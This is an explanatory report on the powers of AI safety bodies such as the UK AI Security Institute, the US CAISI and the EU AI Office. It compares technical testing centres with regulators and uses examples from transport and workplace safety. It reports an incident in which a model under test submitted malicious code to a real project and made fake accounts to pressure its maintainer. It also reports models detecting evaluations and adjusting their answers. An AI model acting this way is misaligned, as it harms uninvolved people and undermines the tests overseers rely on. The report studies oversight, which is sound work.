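# Technical centres and regulators: the authority of AI safety bodies in different countries

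## What AI safety bodies are and how they began

An AI safety body is a public organisation that works to understand or reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023, and within about a year the United States, Japan, the European Union, Canada, South Korea and several others had opened their own or announced plans to. These bodies do similar work but have very different authority. A technical centre, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests AI models, does research and advises, but it cannot compel a developer (a company that builds a model) to do anything. A regulator can apply binding rules to developers and penalise those who break them. One example is the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Governments have combined in different ways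 the many powers that fall between asking for a model and ordering one off the market.

### Frontier models and how to test them

Most of these bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about virology, whereas older AI systems did a single job. Frontier models have no exact definition, and the boundary moves with every release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document of UK AISI, describes the term as contested and also includes narrow systems with a high potential for harm. A technical centre can work with a vague definition because it chooses which models to test, but a regulator needs a threshold that developers can know in advance. The EU AI Act sets the threshold for its rules on the most advanced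 models at $10^{25}$ calculations, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. In 2023 the UK government planned four kinds of evaluation: tests of abilities that would help a criminal or a weapons-maker, tests for harm to society such as bias and manipulation, attempts to break a system's safeguards, and tests for the abilities a model would need to escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. None of these has a pass mark, and the government stated that the institute would not declare any system safe. It also warned that an evaluation may not reveal the limits of what a model can do.

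The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a recent cyber test that illustrates this work. The institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model plays the attacker. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cyber security. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences, and its builders left no deliberate way in, so the attacker has to find one they did not know about. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the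 UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12.

The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result measures what they are able to do. The public version might well refuse a request for the same attack. Outside testers need the developer's help to run such a test, because an ordinary account does not normally give access to a version with the safeguards off.

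Pre-release access lets an outside tester examine a model while the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. What the tester can do varies a lot. In *AI Safety Institutes*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, Variengien and Martinet (2024) distinguish black-box access, in which the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access, in which the tester can also look inside the model. They also distinguish access before a model's final tuning from access after it. Developers had mostly promised access through the same kind of interface that customers use, and Variengien and Martinet thought that a thorough evaluation might require more.

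### Why governments wanted their own tests

In 2023 nearly all the people who tested the most advanced AI models worked for the companies that built them. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, objected to this when he announced the country's AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) complained that developers were "marking their own homework" while competing to build the best model fastest.

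The founding document makes the case more fully. Developers' safety tests followed no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. To judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon, the tester has to know which details the builder would be missing. Only this last argument calls specifically for a government body. Independent private auditors could in principle address the other two, though in 2023 very few organisations of any kind were evaluating frontier models.

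Another reason for creating these bodies was to inform legislation. Sunak asked how a government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand", and he proposed building that understanding first. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, connects the new bodies with the Collingridge dilemma, an old problem in technology policy. A technology is easiest to steer early, when nobody knows what its effects will be, and is hard to change once they are clear. A body that gathers evidence quickly helps governments understand those effects sooner.

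This is a good argument for testing before regulating. It does not show that a government should keep testing without regulating, and Sunak did not claim that it did. A week after the speech, he called the new testing arrangements a start and said "binding requirements" would probably be necessary later, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub Rishi Sunak says*.

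### From Bletchley to Seoul

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, traces the UK institute to a smaller team, the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government announced the taskforce in April 2023 and gave it about £100 million. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, they turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

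Sunak launched the institute on 2 November, the summit's closing day, along with a voluntary deal under which leading developers would let it test new models before public release. The UK government wrote in the founding document that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It also acknowledged that the whole testing programme would "depend on access to frontier AI systems".

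Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a US institute on 1 November, during the summit, as Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world says Sunak* reported. The administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its broad initial tasks included standards for testing models, the authentication of AI-generated content and the mitigation of algorithmic discrimination, according to a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Araujo and colleagues found that by the autumn of 2024 it had only $10 million and around a dozen staff.

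Japan followed in February 2024 with an institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. The institute planned to adopt evaluations that other institutes had developed and announced that it would do no research and development itself.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network to connect these bodies. Ten countries and the EU signed the founding statement. Italy and Germany then left and Kenya joined, so the network had nine countries and the EU when its members first met, in San Francisco that November. Some official documents date the network from that meeting because it was the formal launch. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described themselves as "technical organisations" that help governments understand risks and suggest solutions. One member,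 the EU's AI Office, also had a regulatory role.

### What the new names signalled

All three of the names in that story have since changed, and each time the word "safety" went.

The UK was the first country to rename its institute. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, links the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and the government ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change. This seems right for most of the testing, but the 2023 plan had listed bias and discrimination among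 the institute's priorities, and the government dropped them with the renaming.

Critics suspected that it dropped more. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, saw a pivot from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) interprets a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. On paper, at least, the institute's remit still included the danger that a model itself gets out of control, although "security" could have meant only protection against people who misuse AI. Ten days after the renaming, a ministerial statement in the record kept by Parallel Parliament (2025) described risks "from the models themselves" as something the country could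 not ignore, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. In July 2026 ministers announced that they would break up the science and technology department that housed the institute, as MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported, and the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

The American change was sharper. In June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", although the institute had never regulated anyone. The new centre was to be industry's main point of contact in the government and to concentrate on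 "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and help to protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. Algorithmic discrimination was no longer among its listed concerns. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, interpreted the change as a move from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. However, CAISI remained inside NIST and continued to evaluate models under voluntary agreements.

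In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the pace of AI development and the members' long-term priorities. The new name probably also made membership easier for an American administration that had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. The name fits the members' work since then. In 2026 they met in Seoul again and completed their first joint guidance, on how outside evaluators should choose, run and report tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

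The renamings changed what these bodies focus on and whom they try to please, but gave none of them authority over developers.

### The first wave and the exception

Araujo and colleagues call the British, American and Japanese institutes of 2023 and 2024 the "first wave". All three were part of government, hired technical experts before administrators, and dealt only with the safety of advanced AI. They had no regulatory powers. Their plans centred on evaluations, but by October 2024 only the UK institute had published many results.

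On this account, the lack of powers had advantages. An agency that can fine companies needs procedures to keep it fair, and these slow it down. It also gets drawn into politics, especially in an industry with this much money. The first-wave institutes stayed small and quick, and the British and American ones recruited some of the best-known researchers in the field, including Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving.

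Araujo and colleagues think that being part of government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, because a company that refused might face stronger enforcement later. If so, the voluntary system was never purely voluntary. It relied partly on the state's ability to create, by law, powers that the institutes lacked, and it would presumably work less well once developers stopped expecting such a law.

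The EU's AI Office was the only member of the network of AI safety institutes with regulatory powers. It can request information from developers and apply sanctions to enforce the AI Act, and it also has an AI safety unit that does the kind of work the institutes do. Variengien and Martinet, writing in July 2024 for themselves and not for the OECD, gave it as an example of the new bodies that are "more than technical centres of expertise". *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, says the AI Office "is not an AI Safety Institute". The Commission seems to have given it the duties of an institute as an afterthought, when the network needed an EU member. The think tank doubted that one office could both win developers' trust and enforce the law against them.

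Three years after Bletchley, there are also doubts about relying on voluntary cooperation. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that UK AISI has been highly effective but still has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that the arrangement is under threat because it depends on the companies' goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. In the Zero Energy test, UK AISI was able to establish that two models can break into a well-defended network without help. It could publish the result and advise the government and OpenAI, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to change or withhold either model. Does a safety body need that power over developers, or would having it end the cooperation that made the test possible?

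## The powers a safety body can hold

A safety body can hold many powers between testing a model and ordering its developer to change it, and governments have tried all of them in older industries. The eight powers below run roughly from weakest to strongest. Most of the examples come from transport and workplace safety, where regulators have had decades to refine them.

### From advice to prosecution

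A body with the power to advise recommends a course of action, and the recipient decides whether to follow it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, works this way. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. Investigators found that a missing lock ring had let part of the tail's control mechanism unscrew in flight. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, followed the board's recommendations and rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics take the mechanism apart.

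Testing by consent means the body examines a product or workplace only if the owner agrees. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a programme that provides about 20,000 free, confidential safety visits a year to small and medium-sized businesses, according to OSHA's *On-Site Consultation Program*. The consultants issue no penalties and do not routinely report to OSHA's inspectors. However, OSHA's *On-Site Consultation* explains that the employer must promise before the visit to correct any serious hazard. A government could require the same promise before a voluntary test of an AI model.

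A body with the power to demand information can make a company disclose facts it might prefer to keep private. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order dates from 2021, and its current version took effect in June 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. This power is limited because the regulator sees only the company's account.

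The power to demand access removes that weakness, because the body's own staff can examine the site or product directly. In the UK, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets inspectors enter premises at any reasonable time, or at any time if they think the situation may be dangerous. *Obtaining evidence using section 20 powers*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace regulator, also covers taking and testing samples. For an AI model, the equivalent would be a right for the body to run its own tests, perhaps on a version with the safeguards off.

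A body that can set binding rules decides what every company in an industry must do. Licensing is a strict form of this power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that in the United States a company must meet one set of requirements to build a nuclear reactor and another to operate it. The paper considers a similar system for frontier AI, in which a developer would have to argue that a model is safe before starting to develop it. Because a company cannot proceed without applying for a licence, the regulator does not have to find the product itself.

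The power to order changes applies to one company and one failing. British inspectors use an improvement notice to make a firm correct a failing, such as poor maintenance procedures. They use a prohibition notice to stop an activity that risks serious injury, such as work on a defective scaffold. HSE's *Types of notice* advises that an inspector may serve both over the same incident, the prohibition notice to remove the immediate danger and the improvement notice to correct what led to it. Breckland Council's *Enforcing Health & Safety Law* explains that the firm may not resume a prohibited activity until it has dealt with the problem.

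To stop a product that is already on the market, a safety body must have it withdrawn. In *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021), the law firm Hogan Lovells expected the crash reports to help NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, force recalls of unsafe autonomous vehicles. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, because anyone can download and copy the model's internal parameters.

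The last power is to fine or prosecute a company for what it has already done. Most of the other powers depend on it, because a company could ignore a demand for information if there were no penalty for refusing. Hogan Lovells noted, for example, that companies that failed to report crashes would face substantial civil penalties.

The order of this list is only rough. A small fine is milder than a ban, and a regulator with every power on the list may seldom use the strongest. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes an influential model by the scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who drew sanctions as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion and moves up only if that fails, with coercion as the last resort. A regulator that follows this model spends much of its time on work that a technical centre could also do, but the company knows that the regulator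 may turn to coercion if persuasion fails.

UK AISI has only the first two of these powers. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when a developer refuses to share a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, several of which correspond to powers on this list. It found that the UK has no statutory powers to obtain access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

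### Powers, statutes and influence

A body may lack a power that another part of the same government holds. The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can. The FAA does not have to follow the board's recommendations, but it must reply formally and explain what it is or is not doing. It publishes the recommendations with its replies. American AI policy is similarly divided. CAISI tests models by agreement, while other officials in the Department of Commerce administer export controls. In the UK, no other department has the powers that the safety body lacks, because the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. A body's name is also a poor guide to its powers. *Principles of effective regulation* (2021), from the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, points out that some bodies carry out regulatory functions although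 few people would call them regulators.

A statute does not necessarily give a safety body power over companies. UK AISI has no statute, so ministers could create, rename and move it on their own authority. A statute would make it harder to abolish but might add nothing else. Congress established the NTSB by law and gave it the power to issue subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence or testimony, yet its recommendations are not binding, as PolicyRisk summarises. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives the example of another American body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The Department of Energy must let the board into its nuclear facilities and reply to its recommendations, but it can reject them. A proposal to put an AI institute "on a statutory footing" could therefore mean anything from making it harder to abolish to giving it a veto over releases.

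A safety body can also have influence without the legal power to enforce its advice. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) records acceptance rates of 80% to 83% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate varies so little that it is probably cumulative, and it may overstate the board's influence if recipients accept the cheap recommendations and resist the expensive ones. Still, it is high for advice that anyone can refuse. In 2025 the board closed 67 recommendations as acceptably handled and 9 as unacceptably handled.

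Some of this influence probably comes from the involvement of regulators. The board sent its recommendations about the seaplane to the FAA and its Canadian counterpart as well as to De Havilland, which had reason to expect that the regulators might make the changes compulsory. Advice can fail badly when a change is expensive. After a deadly subway collision in Washington in 2009, a board member pointed out that the NTSB had called for replacing older subway cars years before, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can’t require them* (2009).

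UK AISI has influence of this kind over both developers and ministers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, although developers may not have fixed them all. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI before a committee of MPs: human control, transparency about risks, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He read from a letter that the institute had sent him and named it as one source of his intervention (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The principles are not law, but they could become the starting point for legislation.

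### A way to compare designs

A dangerous model causes no harm if a safety body sees it, finds the danger, and gets somebody to act. The chance that all this happens is

$$P = s \times t \times a$$

where $s$ is the share of dangerous models that the body sees, $t$ is the chance that its tests find the danger in a model it has seen, and $a$ is the chance that a finding leads to effective action. The action may come from the body itself, from another agency, or from a developer who takes the advice.

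The numbers below are invented. In this example, developers sometimes refuse the technical centre's requests and sometimes ignore its findings, but the centre has better testers than the regulator. People disagree about whether legal powers actually reduce a body's expertise.

| | Sees the model ($s$) | Finds the danger ($t$) | Finding leads to action ($a$) | Result ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical centre | 70% | 80% | 60% | 33.6% |
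| Regulator | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36.0% |

The regulator scores slightly higher. But if developers acted on 65% of the technical centre's findings instead of 60%, the centre would reach 36.4% and overtake it. The ranking also reverses if the regulator's tests find 45% of dangers instead of 50%, which lowers its result to 32.4%. Nobody can currently measure any of these quantities to within five percentage points, so the formula cannot settle which design is better. It is more useful for showing where each could improve. Adding ten points to the lowest factor helps most, because the increase is multiplied by the two larger factors. In this example, that means more action on findings for the technical centre and better tests for the regulator.

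A technical centre could see nine models in ten and still miss the most dangerous ones, if the developers who built them are also the ones who refuse access. Access by consent can also change within weeks. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from the two companies. By 11 October, the White House was reportedly reversing a decision to block British testing (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). In the invented example, a fall in the share of models seen from 70% to 30% would cut the technical centre's result from 33.6% to 14.4%.

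The chance of finding a danger is not a fixed property of the testers either. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place dangers on a single scale of severity. Call the level that a government worries about $y^*$ and the model's true level $y_t$. If $r(u)$ is the sensitivity of the tests at severity $u$, the chance that they reveal a model past the threshold is

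$$1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Suppose the sensitivity is 1 at every level. A model exactly at the threshold then has no chance of detection, a model one unit past it has a 63% chance, and a model two units past it has an 86% chance. Detection is least likely just after a model becomes dangerous, when a warning would be most useful. The integral covers only severities above the threshold, so extra tests for milder dangers do not improve detection.

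*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites evidence that frontier models can tell with up to 80% accuracy when they are being evaluated, and that they adjust their answers. This behaviour lowers $t$ for both a technical centre and a regulator, and no legal power over the developer directly corrects it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only dangerous models that already exist, so it leaves out deterrence. Suppose developers would build ten dangerous models without a regulator, but the prospect of penalties makes them fix two before testing. With the results in the table, the technical centre would let through about 6.6 of the ten, and the regulator about 5.1 of the remaining eight. This gap is much bigger than the one between 33.6% and 36%.

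Safety rules can also make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a game between a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose model, and the specialist firms that adapt it. In this game, weak safety standards can have this effect when they apply only to the specialists. Suitable standards for both the creator and the specialists raise safety and performance above their levels without regulation, because each side can rely on the other's effort. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that the effect of a power depends heavily on whom it covers.

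The formula also leaves out delay, so a fix made before launch counts the same as a withdrawal a year later. Bova and colleagues found that competition between developers and uncertainty about AI progress can both make tests slower to detect that a model has crossed a threshold. A regulator may then need more time to prepare an order that will survive a challenge, and late action on an open-weight model may achieve almost nothing.

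Finally, the formula leaves out mistaken orders. If ten of 100 models are dangerous, the regulator in the invented example deals with 3.6 of them on average. If its tests also wrongly flag 5% of the safe models it sees, and it acts on 80% of those findings too, it issues about 3.2 mistaken orders, nearly one for every correct one. Under British workplace law, a firm can challenge a prohibition notice but must not restart the work until after the tribunal, according to Newham Council's *Health and safety at work*. Under a similar rule, an AI developer might have to hold back a safe model while its competitors released theirs. If a technical centre made the same mistake, the developer could ignore it.

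## Testing by consent: the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI can only advise, and it needs consent to test models, so it depends on developers to share them and on ministers to listen. This worked well enough for most of the institute's first three years, but in autumn 2026 it nearly lost access to two of the most important developers. Ministers and MPs have since proposed legal powers that would make the UK less dependent on goodwill.

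### A unit inside the Cabinet Office

UK AISI is a directorate, a unit of a ministry rather than a separate legal body. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, although its website still places it in the old science department. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. A separate AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance leads the government's wider work on AI and reports directly to the prime minister, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI.

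The institute grew out of a taskforce that had about £100 million, and its department now funds it from the departmental budget. No statute protects this funding, so ministers could cut it freely, just as they were free to change the institute's name.

Narayan put the institute's staff at more than 100 technical specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical talent into government although it pays less than the private sector. Staff matter more to a technical centre than to most public bodies because its testers have to find problems that a developer's own researchers missed, and they have little else to offer a company in return for access. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that voluntary cooperation and access to talent had made the institute's work possible, and wants the government to protect both.

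The institute doesn't need anyone's permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In one comparison, it found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Such results help a government estimate how soon a dangerous ability will become available to everyone, but criminals can download an open model as soon as the institute can.

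The institute needs agreements with developers to test closed models. For instance, it has a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind that covers joint research. Such a memorandum records what both sides intend to do and is not normally legally binding. The deal that leading developers made at Bletchley in 2023 was also voluntary. If a company stops cooperating, the institute has no contract to enforce and no regulator it can ask to intervene.

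### From access to report

The developer decides whether to offer a model for pre-release testing, how long before launch, in which version, and with black-box or white-box access. A company that offers a nearly finished model a few days before launch has consented to a test, but has left little time for the institute to find problems or for itself to fix them.

The institute then chooses what to test. In October Narayan said its current evaluations are meant to identify risks early and to test safeguards. These two purposes can require different versions of the same model, because safeguards must be on to be tested but had to be off for the Zero Energy cyber test.

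A model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so testers run each test several times. The number of runs limits what they can conclude. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. If the runs were independent and Astra had the same chance $p$ of success in each, its chance of succeeding in all 12 was $p^{12}$, which is below 5% for any $p$ under about 78%. The result is therefore strong evidence that Astra succeeds at least three-quarters of the time on this test.

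Failures prove much less. A model with a 22% chance of success per run would still fail 12 runs in a row about 5% of the time, since

$$(1 - 0.22)^{12} \approx 0.05$$

An attacker who made 12 attempts with that model would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A dozen failed attempts in a test therefore do not show that a model is harmless, which is one good reason the institute refuses to call any system safe.

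After testing a model, the institute can take the results to the developer, ministers and the public. The developer needs them first because only it can change the model. Advice can also reach the top of government quickly. The prime minister read *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) to MPs when it was a day old. In the passage that Byrne transcribed, the directors warned that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process will go.

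Publication has been more contentious. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that the institute was too secretive about its results. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the MPs wanted it to name the models it had tested before release, summarise its findings and disclose whether it had asked for changes. The institute has moved towards meeting the first two requests, as the Zero Energy results named the models and gave their scores. The third is harder to meet because describing the changes it asked for could show attackers where a model is weak and make other developers less willing to share theirs.

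The developer decides what to do about a finding. If the institute thinks a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees, the company's view prevails. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified this as a weakness of voluntary cooperation. Ministers can urge companies to act but cannot compel them. In the Cabinet Office press release *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

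The institute has not asked for such a power. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that staff want to work out good practice with developers rather than mandate requirements for them. This work could later inform formal technical standards. This is a slower route to influence, although a standard can become binding if a later law refers to it. It also suits the institute because it must ask the same companies for access to their next models.

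### The access dispute of 2026

Doubts about the institute's access to models arose soon after it was founded. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 the science committee raised Politico's reports that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Access seemed much better two years later. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told Parliament on 20 May 2026 that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos. Engaging with a company need not mean fully testing every model, but the statement suggests that no major developer was refusing outright.

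The arrangement began to fail around September. On 25 September, Kelly reported refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic. It was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

The latest refusals stemmed from a White House request, reported on 24 September, that OpenAI and Anthropic hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted the justification "Because they're American companies". A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), gave a more practical reason, that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for models that are good at finding security flaws, because the first government to test such a model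 is also the first that can repair the flaws it finds. It is unclear whether Anthropic's earlier refusal had the same cause.

British ministers and officials spent the following weeks trying to restore access. Narayan described talks with the developers and the US government at the UN General Assembly in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give the institute early access.

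The next day Narayan told Parliament that the government had worked to "retain access" and that the institute's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models. He named only Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example did not prove that either company had resumed sharing. OpenAI, at least, seems to have done so, because the institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, which would have been very difficult without the company's help.

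The dispute shows that access by consent can require more than one party's consent. The institute had spent three years building good relations with developers, but a request from the White House, which did not need a statute either, was apparently enough to override them. OpenAI and Anthropic had much more to lose by offending the US government than by disappointing the British one, and they will face the same choice whenever the two governments disagree.

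A British law might not have prevented the problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the most advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. But a company that had promised the White House it would wait might then have launched late in Britain, or not at all, and the institute would still not have seen the model early. Diplomacy restored access 17 days after the first reports of the request, sooner than most legal disputes are settled.

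The episode also does not show that anybody released a dangerous model untested. The White House wanted American agencies to examine the models first, and those agencies may have found whatever the British testers would have found. The UK lost a second opinion on the models and the chance to prepare its own defences before their release.

### A test that attacked a real project

Developers can refuse the institute's tests, but outsiders may become part of one without knowing it. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), the test ran with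 internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute responded by replaying the scenario under different conditions. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may be due to their recognising the test.

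The incident raises the awkward question of who supervises the institute. Ministers are responsible for it, as they are for every other part of their department, and could restrict its tests or replace its managers. Parliament can question the institute in public. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which MPs heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the institute and senior officials. The MPs asked the companies how they work with the institute. A committee can embarrass a public body and recommend changes but cannot impose them.

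The maintainer could in principle have complained to the police or gone to court, as anyone could after an attack on their software. Apart from these general remedies and the minister, there was no specialist regulator to turn to. The UK has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, so no AI-specific rule obliged the institute to disclose what had happened. To its credit, it published its investigation anyway. But Sunak created the institute because he thought companies should not be left to assess their own work, and the main published accounts of this incident came from the institute, which ran the test, and the company that built the model.

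### The committee's ten gaps

The committee followed its October hearing with *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The MPs praised the institute's work as "invaluable" and did not criticise it for lacking powers that nobody had given it. Their complaint was about the absence of a legal framework around it. The full list of gaps is:

1. The UK has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk it will tolerate.
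2. No public body has a statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify developers' claims about safety.
4. Controls are too weak on how developers train and contain models, and on how they use them internally before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
7. Nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
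8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate for people whom AI harms.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Closing only one of the gaps would often be of little use. A British body with a right of access but no power to halt deployment could find a model dangerous and be unable to stop its release. If it had that power but no agreed level of risk for using it, it would have trouble defending its decision in court, or even explaining to the developer what to change. Incident reports and whistleblowers matter even where access is complete, because they can reveal problems that a government's own testers did not think to look for.

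The fourth gap is that testing a model before release can still be too late to prevent harm. If a company uses a powerful model to write its code or design the model's successor, the model can cause harm long before anyone outside the company can buy it. The institute wrote in October that risks were now emerging during development. A right to test models "before release" would not necessarily cover a model that a company never intends to release.

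The eighth gap most affects a body that relies on persuasion, because even a willing developer cannot recall an open-weight model after testing finds a problem. The committee pointed out that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, and that British firms may adopt them widely because they are cheap. UK AISI can test these models once they are public, but it then has to advise the people who use them or defend against them.

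The MPs did not think any one law would be enough, so they suggested combining five approaches: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. The UK holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and the committee has asked for evidence on how the government could use this to secure the convention. A treaty could partly solve the problem of jurisdiction by covering companies that a British statute cannot easily reach.

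The committee wants the government, which is accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable, while institutes and universities supply the evidence. UK AISI would keep roughly its present job, and the new powers would go elsewhere. The committee's case for a separate regulator follows from the same division between deciding and supplying evidence.

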